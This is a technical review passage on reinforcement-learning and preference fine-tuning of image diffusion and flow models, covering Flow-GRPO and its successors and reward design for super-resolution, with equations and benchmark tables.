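$$x_{t-\delta} = x_t - \delta\,v_\theta(x_t,t) - \frac{\sigma_t^2\,\delta}{2t}\,\hat{x}_1 + \sigma_t\sqrt{\delta}\,\epsilon, \qquad \sigma_t = a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}.$$

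The sampler takes the usual step, removes a little more of the estimated old noise, and adds fresh Gaussian noise ε in its place. The constant a is the noise level that the developers tune.

Suppose t = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a = 0.7, and the noise estimate is exact. The usual step leaves noise with a coefficient of 0.4, the correct amount for t = 0.4. The correction lowers the coefficient to 0.351, and fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.221 raises the total to √(0.351² + 0.221²), or about 0.415. The image is slightly too noisy because the distributions match exactly only in the limit of very short steps. With a step a quarter as long, the excess falls below 0.001.

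Each step now has a Gaussian distribution. Its mean μ_θ is the right-hand side of the update without the last term, and its variance is σ_t²δ. The ratio for a step follows from two distances:

$$\log \rho_t = \frac{\lVert x_{t-\delta}-\mu_{\text{old}}\rVert^2 - \lVert x_{t-\delta}-\mu_\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\delta}.$$

It rises when the updated generator's mean moves closer to the step the old generator took. Training pulls the mean towards that step if the candidate has a positive advantage and pushes it away if the advantage is negative.

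The KL divergence from the reference model also has an exact formula, because both distributions are Gaussian with the same variance:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\lVert \mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\delta} = \frac{\delta}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{a}+\frac{a}{2}\Big)^2\,\frac{1-t}{t}\,\lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2.$$

The second form uses Flow-GRPO's choice of σ_t. The factor (1 − t)/t is 1/9 at t = 0.9, near the beginning of generation, and 9 at t = 0.1, near the end, so the same change in velocity is penalized 81 times as heavily at the later point. The penalty therefore restrains changes to fine detail much more than changes to layout.

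### How much noise, and how many steps

Liu and colleagues tested the noise level on prompts for images containing written words. At a = 0.1, there was too little exploration and the reward rose slowly. Raising a to 0.7 sped up learning, but raising it further to 1.0 brought no more benefit. Still higher values ruined the images, the reward fell to zero, and training failed. One reason may be that, as calculated above, the excess noise after a step grows with a. At t = 0.5 and a step length of 0.1, setting a to 1 leaves a noise coefficient of 0.436 when it should be 0.4.

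Xue, Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in *DanceGRPO* (2025), which adapts GRPO to diffusion and flow models for images and video. On FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image flow model, lowering their noise setting from 0.3 clearly weakened learning, while raising it sometimes left visible noise in images after training.

Flow-GRPO also cuts sampling steps during training from 40 to 10, which made training more than four times faster on all three tasks without lowering the final reward. Cutting to five steps did not consistently help and sometimes slowed learning. The ten-step pictures have shifted colours and blurred details, but GRPO only compares candidates for the same prompt, so a defect that lowers every score in a group by the same amount cancels when the group mean is subtracted. After training, the generator uses 40 steps again.

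### Results on rules and on a learned preference

The three tasks use groups of 24 images at 512 by 512 pixels. Two use rule-based rewards, and the third uses PickScore, a learned reward.

The GenEval benchmark tests composition by using an object detector to check whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions. Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 63% to 95%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, scored 84%. The score for placing objects correctly improved most, from 24% to 99%, and the score for counting rose from 50% to 95%.

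The reward and the test use the same kind of detector, so part of the gain could come from pictures that suit the detector. Results under other conditions make it unlikely that this explains most of the gain. A generator trained on 60 classes of object improved from 64% to 90% when tested on 20 other classes. One trained on prompts for two to four objects also improved at drawing five or six, from 13% to 48%. On T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark with quite different objects and relationships, the score for two-dimensional spatial relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while the texture score fell slightly, from 0.734 to 0.724.

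In the text-rendering task, each prompt asks for a sign with specific text on it. Flow-GRPO raised the score from 59% to 92%. The score is the average edit-distance reward, which gives partial credit, so 92% is not the share of signs with perfect text.

**Human preference.** PickScore rose from 21.72 to 23.31 with the KL penalty. This result is harder to interpret than the other two, because a higher PickScore only means that a learned model predicts people would prefer the new pictures.

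Flow-GRPO also did better on composition and human preference than supervised fine-tuning on the best image in each group, reward-weighted training, and preference-pair training. All methods used the same group size in these comparisons.

### What the KL penalty protects

Liu and colleagues repeated each run without the KL penalty. They generated images from DrawBench, a varied set of prompts, and scored the images with several quality models, including DeQA and a simple aesthetic predictor built on CLIP.

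| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the task | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | no | 95% | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | yes | 95% | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering | no | 93% | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | yes | 92% | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
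| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

Under the GenEval reward, the runs with and without the penalty reach the same task score, but without the penalty DeQA drops from 4.07 to 2.77. The reward doesn't measure how a picture looks, so it does not discourage this drop. The penalty prevents almost all of it. The penalty also slows training, but Liu and colleagues say that stopping an unpenalised run early would not give the same result, because the penalised run reaches the same high reward while maintaining image quality.

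When PickScore is the reward, removing the penalty barely changes the scores, but different seeds then give nearly identical images in a single style. Flow-GRPO shows this collapse only through sample images and does not measure diversity, so it is unclear how much variety the model lost even with the penalty.

The quality metrics miss the collapse because they score each picture separately, so adding more metrics of this kind would not help.

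Liu and colleagues suggest that overlap between the evaluation metrics and the reward is another reason quality appears to hold up under PickScore. PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score were all trained on human judgments of pictures. If all three overrate saturated colours, for example, training on PickScore will increase saturation and raise the other two scores as well. A metric can reveal such damage only if it doesn't share the reward's error. This is why DeQA was so informative for GenEval, whose reward hardly depends on appearance.

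In *DanceGRPO*, Xue and colleagues trained FLUX on HPS, another preference model, and its HPS rose from 0.304 to 0.372. PickScore, on a scale a hundred times smaller than the one above, also rose, from 0.224 to 0.230. But GenEval fell from 0.659 to 0.561, and the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, fell from 0.405 to 0.376. Someone who checked only PickScore would have missed that the generator had become worse at following prompts. Adding the CLIP score to the reward raised GenEval to 0.687. The same HPS-only training improved GenEval on the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the damage depends on the generator as well as the reward.

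DanceGRPO omits the KL penalty by default because removing it made little difference to performance in its experiments. Its sample images show different seeds producing similar pictures after training. Flow-GRPO's PickScore runs suggest how both can be true, since the penalty had almost no effect on scores but a large effect on variety. A later section covers other remedies for lost variety.

### Where the differences within a group come from

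Flow-GRPO's candidates differ because each starts from its own noise and receives fresh noise at every step. The generator controls only its response to the noise added at each step. It can't make a favourable starting noise more likely, because starting noise always comes from the same Gaussian distribution.

Suppose one starting noise leads to pictures with a PickScore near 21 and another to pictures near 23, while the noise added during generation changes the score by only 0.2 either way. A group with two candidates from each start might score 20.8, 21.2, 22.8 and 23.2. The mean is 22 and the standard deviation about 1.02, giving advantages of −1.18, −0.78, 0.78 and 1.18. The candidate at 21.2 is the better of the two from its start, yet training makes its generation steps less likely. Over many groups such errors average out, but they make each update noisier. Comparing only candidates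 with the same start gives advantages of −1 and +1 in each pair, so training favors the better candidate's steps.

Later methods restrict the variation in different ways:

| Method | Starting noise within a group | Noise during generation |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | Different for each candidate | At every step |
| DanceGRPO | Shared | At every step |
| MixGRPO | Shared | At four consecutive steps |
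| TempFlow-GRPO | Four starts, each shared by six candidates | At one step at a time |
| BranchGRPO | Shared | Along a common path that splits at four steps |

**Shared starting noise.** DanceGRPO generates all candidates for a prompt from the same starting noise. Xue and colleagues report that different starting noise always led to reward hacking and unstable training in video generation. Their evidence is a visual comparison on HunyuanVideo, a text-to-video model, for a prompt about water splashing in a glass. They also share noise for still images but report no separate comparison. Flow-GRPO trained successfully on still images with different starting noise, so sharing is not essential there. The drawback of sharing is that each group explores variations from only one starting point.

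*MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) adds noise only within a window of four of the 25 sampling steps and uses the deterministic sampler for the rest. Only the steps with added noise have probabilities to adjust, so training computes updates for four steps instead of the 14 in DanceGRPO's standard setting. The window starts at the earliest steps, when the image is noisiest, and moves one step later every 25 training iterations.

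On FLUX, this cut the time per iteration from 291 seconds to about 150 and raised ImageReward to 1.629, compared with 1.436 for DanceGRPO and 1.088 for the original model. DanceGRPO limited to four random steps was just as fast, but its ImageReward fell to 1.335. The time saving therefore comes from updating fewer steps, while the window preserves quality. When Li and colleagues trained only on HPS and the CLIP score, MixGRPO's lead on ImageReward was smaller, at 1.416 against 1.314.

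A window fixed on the earliest steps gave an ImageReward of 1.580, close to the moving window's score and better than the 1.513 from a window at random positions. A different noise formula, Coefficients-Preserving Sampling, raised the moving window's score slightly, to 1.645. This formula keeps the proportions of image and noise closer to those the flow model was trained on, which addresses the excess noise calculated earlier.

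The deterministic steps after the window can use a faster solver. The fastest version of MixGRPO uses 8 sampling steps and takes 83 seconds per iteration, 71% less than DanceGRPO. Its ImageReward of 1.624 is nearly as high as the full method's.

TempFlow-GRPO follows a deterministic path to a chosen step, adds noise only there to create several branches, and completes each branch deterministically. Any difference in reward between the branches must therefore come from that step. Flow-GRPO, in contrast, gives every step in a trajectory the same credit.

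He, Fu and colleagues used this design in *TempFlow-GRPO* (2025) to measure how the effect of noise depends on the step at which it is added. For 200 prompts, they added noise at one step at a time and compared the PickScores of 24 candidates. The within-group spread in scores was largest when the noise was added in the first three steps and close to zero when it was added near the end. Candidates that share a starting noise can therefore still differ considerably if noise is added in the first few steps.

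Standard GRPO does not account for this pattern. Each step's gradient contains the factor √(δ(1 − t)/t), which is largest near t = 0, where noise hardly affects the reward. He and colleagues multiply each step's contribution by its noise strength, σ_t√δ, which cancels the dependence on t and leaves a factor proportional to the step length δ. They also compute advantages only among candidates that share a prompt and starting noise, as in the paired example above.

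Single-step branching takes more sampling. With ten steps and six branches at each, one starting noise requires about 280 network evaluations and produces 60 images to score, compared with 60 evaluations and six images for six ordinary trajectories. He et al. nevertheless report faster progress than Flow-GRPO per GPU-hour as well as per training step, so the more precise credit assignment appears to outweigh the extra computation.

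*BranchGRPO* (2025), by Li, Wang and colleagues, generates the whole group of candidates as a tree. The candidates start on one path, and every path splits in two at steps 0, 3, 6 and 9 of 20, giving 16 finished pictures. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) identifies this repeated splitting as the main difference from TempFlow-GRPO, where each branch starts from the original path and never splits again.

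At a split, the noise for branch b is

$$\xi_b = \frac{\xi_0 + s\,\eta_b}{\sqrt{1+s^2}},$$

where the branches share ξ₀ and each has its own η_b. Every ξ_b is still standard Gaussian noise, so each finished picture, taken alone, has the same distribution as one from the ordinary noisy sampler. The correlation between two branches is 1/(1 + s²), or 0.5 at s = 1 and about 0.06 at s = 4. Training worked best at s = 4. Smaller values explored too little, and s = 8 made the early stage unstable. Early splits also raised the reward faster than late ones, in line with the measurements in *TempFlow-GRPO*.

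The tree gives each step its own advantage. The method averages the rewards of all the pictures generated from a branch, using weights, and compares the result with that of other branches at the same depth. An early decision that leads to eight good pictures therefore receives credit for all eight.

In a comparison with DanceGRPO on FLUX, sharing the early path reduced the time per iteration from 698 to 493 seconds, and skipping the gradient at some steps reduced it to 314. Quality improved much less. In the main comparison, the best version of BranchGRPO scored 0.369 on HPS and DanceGRPO scored 0.360, although the BranchGRPO abstract mentions gains of up to 16% in alignment scores.

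Shared paths could make the candidates too similar. To check, Li and colleagues compared 4,096 pictures from BranchGRPO with 4,096 from DanceGRPO and found the two sets almost indistinguishable in CLIP's feature space. This suggests that branching itself does little to reduce variety. But DanceGRPO already makes different seeds look alike, and the comparison doesn't include the original model, so it is weak evidence that training preserves variety.

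### Learning without noisy steps

*DiffusionNFT* (2025) uses the flow-matching loss of ordinary training instead of step probabilities. It blends a finished candidate with new noise and has the network predict the velocity, as if the candidate were a training image. The reward determines whether the update moves the prediction towards that candidate or away from it. Since the method doesn't depend on how the sampler reached the candidate, the sampler can be deterministic, and different starting noise can supply all the variety.

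*MeanFlowNFT* (2026) summarises the procedure. A reward r between 0 and 1 makes each candidate partly a positive example, with weight r, and partly a negative one, with weight 1 − r. One network serves both purposes through two combinations of the old velocity and the new:

$$v^+ = (1-\lambda)\,v_{\text{old}} + \lambda\,v_\theta, \qquad v^- = (1+\lambda)\,v_{\text{old}} - \lambda\,v_\theta.$$

The loss compares both with the true velocity v of the blended candidate:

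$$L = r\,\lVert v^+ - v\rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v^- - v\rVert^2.$$

When r is high, the first term dominates and moves v_θ towards the candidate. When r is low, the second dominates and moves v_θ away.

If the old velocity is accurate for the old generator's own pictures, setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

$$v_\theta = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2}{\lambda}\operatorname{Cov}(r, v \mid x_t).$$

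The covariance is over the candidates and noise that could have produced the blend x_t. DiffusionNFT therefore does not need random steps, but it still needs candidates with different rewards. If every candidate scores the same, the covariance is zero and the generator does not change.

*DiffusionNFT* reports up to 25 times the efficiency of Flow-GRPO. *MixGRPO* compares the final image quality of both methods and its own on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. DiffusionNFT scored higher than Flow-GRPO on ImageReward (1.494 against 1.457) and PickScore (0.235 against 0.232), but lower on HPS (0.313 against 0.331). MixGRPO had the highest HPS and PickScore of the three.

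Advantage Weighted Matching also trains on finished candidates with the flow-matching loss, but multiplies each candidate's loss by its group-relative advantage. A positive advantage pulls the predicted velocity towards the candidate, and a negative one pushes it away. When the advantage is negative, the weighted squared error falls without bound as the prediction gets worse, so training also needs a limit on how far the generator can move.

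### Use in a released model

Developers of large models have adopted Flow-GRPO despite these faster alternatives. One example is *JoyAI-Image* (2026), in which Song, Li and colleagues at the Chinese retailer JD describe a model, released that May, that understands images and uses a 16-billion-parameter generator to create and edit them. Reinforcement learning is the last stage of its text-to-image training, after pre-training, further training on selected high-quality images, and supervised fine-tuning on text rendering and multiple views of a scene.

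Song and colleagues mainly follow Flow-GRPO, including the KL penalty. They combine an aesthetic reward with a prompt-matching reward, much as DanceGRPO combines HPS with the CLIP score. Their text-to-image benchmarks compare the finished model with other systems, so they don't show how much the reinforcement-learning stage contributed.

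## Super-resolution: many sharp images for one blurred input

A low-resolution photograph determines the subject, the layout and most of the colour, so a super-resolution model has to guess only the missing fine detail. Its candidates for one input therefore look much more alike than Flow-GRPO's, which are generated from text prompts that leave most of the picture unspecified. The scorer has to judge small differences in texture, some faithful to the original scene and some invented.

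### Why averaging gives blur

On common test sets, a model enlarges a picture from 128 by 128 pixels to 512 by 512, so every input pixel becomes 16 output pixels. If shrinking a picture averaged each block of 16, any block with the right average would fit the input, whether it showed plain grey, a strand of hair or the gap between two bricks. Real photographs also have unknown blur, noise and compression, so even more originals could have produced them.

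Suppose two neighbouring pixels in a fine stripe were originally either (0, 1) or (1, 0), with equal probability. A model that outputs one of these patterns has a squared error of 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, an average of 1. A model that always outputs grey, (0.5, 0.5), has a lower average error of 0.5, even though neither possible original is grey.

The same holds in general. Let x be the original, y the input, x̂ the model's answer, and x* = E[x | y] the average of all possible originals, weighted by their probability. For a given input,

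$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert x-x^*\rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{x}-x^*\rVert^2,$$

so the error is lowest when x̂ = x*. This average, the posterior mean, typically looks too smooth, as *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (2024) notes. The alternative in *Posterior Sampling for Image Restoration using Explicit Patch Priors* (2021) is to draw one of the possible originals at random, which gives a sharp picture. A random draw varies around x* as much as the true original does, so its expected squared error is exactly twice the minimum, as in the stripe example. On PSNR, a logarithmic measure of squared error, doubling the error costs about 3 decibels.

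Blau and Michaeli described this conflict in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017). For squared error, *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the exact curve, which Freirich and colleagues derived in 2021:

$$D(P) = D^* + \big(\max\{P^*-P,\,0\}\big)^2.$$

D* is the lowest possible error. P is the distance between the distribution of a model's outputs and the distribution of real images, and P* is that distance for posterior means. The extra error grows with the square of P* − P, so closing half the gap to real images adds only a quarter as much error as closing all of it.

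### From seeds to preference pairs

*DP²O-SR* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses variation between seeds, which many developers of super-resolution models regard as a defect, as training material. It starts from two existing super-resolution models, C-SD2 and C-FLUX. C-SD2 is a diffusion model with 0.8 billion parameters, built on Stable Diffusion 2, and C-FLUX is a flow model with 12 billion, built on FLUX. For each of 30,000 low-resolution images, a model generates up to M = 64 candidates from different seeds. On eight GPUs this took about 168 hours for C-SD2 and 432 for C-FLUX.

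The reward combines nine learned metrics. Three are full-reference (LPIPS, TOPIQ-FR and AFINE-FR) and compare the candidate with the true high-resolution image. Six are no-reference, including MUSIQ and MANIQA. The method stretches each metric so that the worst candidate in the group gets 0 and the best gets 1:

$$\bar{s}_m = \frac{s_m - s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}.$$

It then averages the stretched scores within each type and gives each type half the weight. Each full-reference metric therefore counts for one sixth of the reward, and each no-reference metric for one twelfth.

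Wu and colleagues take the N candidates with the highest rewards and the N with the lowest, and pair each of the high ones with each of the low ones, making N² pairs. They train on these pairs with a diffusion version of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons. The loss for a better image w and a worse image l is

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\text{ref}}) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big).$$

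Training adds noise to both images, and e is a model's squared error in predicting that noise. The subscripts θ and ref refer to the model in training and a frozen copy of the original, σ is the logistic function, and β sets the weight of the comparison. The loss falls when, relative to the copy, the trained model gets better at denoising w or worse at denoising l.

DPO and GRPO both compare candidates for the same input, so neither needs a value model. In a group of two candidates with different rewards, GRPO's group-relative advantages are +1 and −1, and DPO gives its two images the same weights at the start of training. DPO does not need the step probabilities that Flow-GRPO had to construct, so it works with a deterministic sampler. However, DP²O-SR generates all its candidates once, from the original model, whereas GRPO keeps sampling from the model as it changes. Plain DPO also uses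 only the order of the two rewards, so a trivial difference counts as much as a large one.

### How many candidates, and which pairs

Raising M improved the final reward and made training more stable, with diminishing returns as M approached 64. With more seeds, the average candidate stays about the same, but the best gets better and the worst gets worse, so the contrast within each pair is stronger.

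The ratio N/M sets how much of the group the pairs cover. At 1/2, the pairs include every candidate, even those near the middle whose order is least reliable, while at 1/16 they include only the extremes. C-SD2 did best at 1/4, and lower ratios often made its reward collapse. C-FLUX did best at 1/16 and worse at 1/2. The final settings were N = 8 of 32 for C-SD2 (64 pairs per image) and N = 4 of 64 for C-FLUX (16 pairs per image).

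Wu and colleagues conclude that large models can learn from a few strong contrasts while small ones need more redundancy. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in architecture and how they generate images, so the experiment doesn't show that size causes the difference. Comparing two sizes of the same model would be a better test.

Two weights then adjust how much each pair counts:

$$w_{\text{pair}} = |R_w - R_l| + 1 - \mu_{\text{gap}}, \qquad w_{\text{group}} = \sigma_g + 1 - \mu_\sigma.$$

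Here μ_gap is the average reward gap among the group's pairs, σ_g is the within-group reward spread, and μ_σ is the average of σ_g over all groups. The method multiplies the two weights. If the average gap is 0.5, a pair with a gap of 0.7 gets a pair weight of 1.2, and one with a gap of 0.3 gets 0.8.

Without either weight, the trained model's reward was 0.645. The pair weight alone raised it to 0.648, the group weight alone to 0.649, and both together to 0.651. These gains are small compared with that of preference training itself, which raised C-FLUX from about 0.51 to 0.65 on RealSR, a test set of real photographs. There are no error bars, so the order of the four figures may not be reliable.

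### What the group weight measures

The stated purpose of the group weight is to favour inputs whose candidates vary more in perceptual quality. But the reward has already stretched every metric to the same range within each group, which removes the information about how much quality varied. Consider two groups of three candidates, scored by two metrics for which higher is better:

| | Narrow range, metrics agree | Wide range, metrics disagree |
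|---|---|---|
| Full-reference metric, raw | 0.40, 0.41, 0.42 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 |
| No-reference metric, raw | 70, 71, 72 | 80, 65, 50 |
| Full-reference metric, stretched | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| No-reference metric, stretched | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| Reward | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Spread σ_g | 0.41 | 0 |

The candidates on the left are nearly identical, yet their group gets the larger weight. If the average spread is 0.2, the weights are 1.21 and 0.80. Making the raw differences on the left ten times larger would not change the weights.

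The weight therefore depends mainly on whether the metrics agree. It also depends on how the scores are spread between the extremes, because one ruined candidate can set the minimum and squeeze the others near 1. Favouring agreement may be useful, since a ranking that nine metrics share is probably more reliable than one they disagree on. But it gives less weight to inputs where realism and fidelity conflict, and it does not stop the method from learning from differences too small to see.

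A method must compute the spread before rescaling each group, or divide each metric by a constant taken from the whole dataset, to measure the actual range. *OARS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses raw rewards and discards any group with a high average and a low variance, because its candidates are all good and nearly the same. SuperFlow, a text-to-image method that Liu and colleagues describe in their GRPO survey, samples more images for prompts with high reward variance. GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation has the opposite effect, as discussed in the section on Pref-GRPO.

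### Fidelity against invented detail

The two kinds of metric fail in opposite directions. In sample images from *DP²O-SR*, training on full-reference metrics alone smooths away detail, and training on no-reference metrics alone adds detail that the original did not contain. Yi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO-SR*, measured the same effect on RealSR with a different model and a smaller set of metrics:

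| Reward | LPIPS (lower is better) | DISTS (lower) | MUSIQ (higher) | CLIPIQA (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.2689 | 0.2001 | 69.06 | 0.6617 |
| Full-reference only | 0.2642 | 0.1978 | 67.68 | 0.6359 |
| No-reference only | 0.2866 | 0.2102 | 69.80 | 0.6914 |

Each reward improved the metrics of its own kind and worsened the others, including LPIPS, DISTS and CLIPIQA, which neither reward contained.

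*DP²O-SR* gives the two types of metric equal weight in its reward, but the no-reference metrics improved more consistently. Across both models and both test sets, the six no-reference metrics in the reward improved in 23 of 24 comparisons. The three full-reference metrics improved in only 7 of 12, and AFINE-FR got worse in three of its four. The normalisation may be part of the reason. If the no-reference metrics mostly agree while the full-reference metrics disagree and partly cancel, the no-reference average will have a wider spread. It would then determine most of the rankings, despite its nominal weight of one half.

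Results on metrics outside the reward are also mixed. Three further no-reference metrics rose for both models on both test sets, but like Flow-GRPO's preference metrics, they may share errors with the reward. PSNR for C-SD2 fell from 22.46 to 21.48 on synthetic test images (roughly 25% more squared error) and from 23.61 to 22.49 on RealSR, while PSNR for C-FLUX hardly changed. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to the perception–distortion trade-off, and some loss of PSNR is indeed expected when images become sharper. But PSNR alone can't show whether the new detail is a plausible guess or a mistake.

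People preferred the trained version of C-SD2 over the original in 67.5% of comparisons, and the trained version of C-FLUX in 69.5%. Ten participants per model judged 20 scenes. They saw the low-quality input but not the true high-resolution image, so they could spot implausible details but not convincing false ones.

Training also made the results more consistent. Over ten seeds per input on RealSR, the standard deviation of MUSIQ fell from 1.79 to 0.81 for C-SD2 and from 2.15 to 0.93 for C-FLUX. Wu and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness, which is probably useful to someone restoring a single photograph. But it also means that a second round of sampling would give the model weaker contrasts to learn from.

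Zhao and colleagues doubt that different seeds give useful variety. They think the input constrains a super-resolution model so tightly that new seeds produce only random changes in texture, which they call pseudo-diversity. *OARS* therefore samples from the general image model as it was before super-resolution training, because its outputs vary more. It trains a small adapter on that model and later merges the adapter into the super-resolution version. The gains in *DP²O-SR* show that seed variation has some use, but not that it is the best source of candidates.

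### FinPercep-RM: scoring where the defects are

Wu and colleagues found that training on whole-image scores could still improve local detail. With the same seed, the trained C-FLUX drew the veins of an insect's wing more accurately and left the reflections on its head almost unchanged. *FinPercep-RM* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) shows how the same kind of score can also fail to penalize local damage.

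If a scorer simply averaged quality over the picture, lowering the quality of 2% of the area from 70 to 20 would reduce the score by 1 point. Raising the other 98% by 3 points would add 2.94, so a picture with a mangled eye and slightly crisper surroundings would score higher. Real scorers are more complicated, but Liu and colleagues find that CLIP-IQA and MANIQA give nearly the same score to an image and a copy with a small distortion, while people rate the copy clearly lower. A later section covers text-to-image rewards that also miss artifacts.

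FinPercep-RM adds a defect map to CLIP-IQA. A decoder uses the scorer's internal features to predict a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, indicating how likely and how severe a defect is there. The model multiplies its deepest features by a reduced version of the map before computing the final score, so the score depends directly on where the defects are.

To train the map, Liu and colleagues made 30,000 pictures with known local damage. They degraded clean photographs, restored them with several diffusion models, and pasted regions of the restored versions into the clean originals. Some regions had random shapes and others followed the outlines of objects. The target map combines differences in pixel values with differences in features from DINOv3, a general vision network. A ranking loss also requires the clean picture to score above the mixed one, and the mixed one above the fully restored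 one.

These labels count any difference from the original as a defect, even detail that a viewer would accept. If a restoration model draws a different but convincing pattern of leaves, the target map marks the leaves as damaged. FinPercep-RM computes its reward from the output alone, but it was trained on labels that favour fidelity to the original.

When Liu and colleagues used the full scorer from the start, the generator's training became unstable because small local penalties pushed the updates back and forth. They therefore train the scorer and the generator in stages. The generator learns first from plain CLIP-IQA, then from a version with a small decoder, and later from versions with larger decoders and extra adapter layers. On RealLQ250, a set of real low-quality photographs, the generator DiT4SR had a MUSIQ score of 71.83 before reinforcement learning and 73.46 after staged training.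 Without the stages it reached only 71.98, so nearly all of the gain on this metric depended on them.

The comparison with plain CLIP-IQA as the reward shows reward hacking clearly. On RealSR, DiT4SR's results were:

| | Before | Trained on CLIP-IQA | Trained on FinPercep-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-IQA (higher is better) | 0.550 | 0.596 | 0.598 |
| MUSIQ (higher) | 68.07 | 66.79 | 70.89 |
| MANIQA (higher) | 0.661 | 0.642 | 0.678 |
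| LPIPS (lower) | 0.319 | 0.332 | 0.302 |

Training on CLIP-IQA raised the CLIP-IQA score and worsened the other three. Liu and colleagues obtained these figures with ReFL, which passes the reward's gradient back into the generator. They repeated the comparison on RealLQ250 with DPO and GRPO. MANIQA started at 0.632. With all three methods, it fell to between 0.602 and 0.615 under the CLIP-IQA reward and rose to between 0.645 and 0.658 under FinPercep-RM, so the choice of reward mattered more than the choice of training method.

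In the user study, people judged images from the FinPercep-RM version more realistic than those from the original DiT4SR in 78.9% of comparisons, and more faithful in 76.8%. The FinPercep-RM version also won at least 72% of comparisons on both questions against three other models. The study did not include the version trained on plain CLIP-IQA. Comparing against that version would have been the most direct test of whether the defect map prevents damage that people notice.

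### Rewards that decide how much to invent

Three papers from March 2026, *RefReward-SR*, *GDPO-SR* and *OARS*, balance fidelity and detail differently. In *RefReward-SR*, Song, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a multimodal language model to judge each result against the low-resolution input. Their annotators ranked groups of four high-resolution versions by how well the detail fitted the input and how natural it looked, and 4,699 groups remained after filtering.

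The judge agreed with human rankings on 85.0% of pairs, about as often as annotators agreed with one another (84.7%). LPIPS reached 62.5%, MUSIQ 60.9% and PSNR 41.8%. The judge's agreement was 80.2% on groups that included two unfamiliar super-resolution models. Annotators preferred a generated image to the true photograph in 12.8% of comparisons for the model HYPIR and 14.2% for LucidFlux. A full-reference metric cannot rank a generated image above the true photograph, because it gives the photograph a perfect score by definition.

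RefReward-SR also scores up to four crops and averages their scores with the whole picture's score, weighted by area. The crops show details more closely, but a small defect still has a limited effect on the final score. If a single crop covers 10% of the picture and its score drops by 3 points, the final score drops by only 0.27 unless the whole picture's score drops too. Removing the crops reduced agreement on the groups with unfamiliar models from 80.2% to 78.1%.

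Song and colleagues then trained C-FLUX with GRPO, using the judge's score plus DeQA minus LPIPS as the reward. Removing either LPIPS or the judge's score raised MUSIQ but made the images less faithful, so a developer who relied on MUSIQ would have dropped both terms. Without LPIPS in the reward, MUSIQ on RealSR rose from 71.70 to 74.55, but the LPIPS distance grew from 0.320 to 0.403, worse than before training. Without the judge, MUSIQ rose to 73.48, but sample images showed twisted structures.

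In a user study with 15 volunteers and 20 images, the GRPO version won 72.7% of its comparisons against the other four models. The DP²O-SR version of C-FLUX won 67.1% and the original C-FLUX 60.2%. Participants followed the same criteria as the annotators whose rankings trained the judge, which may have favoured the GRPO version.

GDPO-SR uses a formula in place of a learned judge. It measures how much of each image is smooth and how much is detailed, and weights the metrics accordingly:

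$$R = \rho_s\,\bar{s}_{\text{PSNR}} + \rho_d\,\frac{\bar{s}_{\text{MANIQA}}+\bar{s}_{\text{MUSIQ}}}{2}, \qquad \rho_s+\rho_d=1.$$

PSNR gets 70% of the weight for a picture that is 70% plain wall, while the two no-reference metrics get 80% for foliage that is 80% detailed. Compared with fixed weights of one half, this raised MUSIQ from 68.42 to 69.42 and CLIPIQA from 0.633 to 0.676. The fixed weights gave slightly better LPIPS and DISTS, although *GDPO-SR* describes them as worse on every metric. The formula takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but it assumes that people care less about accuracy where there is more detail, which is doubtful for printed text or a face.

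OARS adjusts the balance to the quality of the input. Its judge predicts the fidelity F of the result, between 0 and 1, and the quality Q of the input and the output, between 1 and 5. The reward is

$$R = F\,Q_{\text{in}} + F^{\,Q_{\text{in}}/7}\,(Q_{\text{out}}-Q_{\text{in}}).$$

Suppose restoration raises quality by one point and fidelity is 0.8 instead of 1. For a very poor input with Q_in = 1, the loss of fidelity lowers the first term by 0.20 and the second by 0.03. For a good input with Q_in = 4, it lowers them by 0.80 and 0.12. The model therefore has more freedom to invent detail when the input is bad. In this example the first term accounts for most of the reduction, although Zhao and colleagues emphasise the exponent.

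### Restoring variety to one-step models

Fast super-resolution models produce their result in a single step, directly from the low-resolution image. They use no noise, so they give the same output every time and offer nothing to compare. GDPO-SR adds noise to the compressed input z and then removes it in one step:

$$\tilde{z} = \sqrt{\alpha_a}\,z + \sqrt{\beta_a}\,\epsilon, \qquad z_{\text{SR}} = \frac{\tilde{z}-\sqrt{\beta_d}\,\hat{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\alpha_d}}.$$

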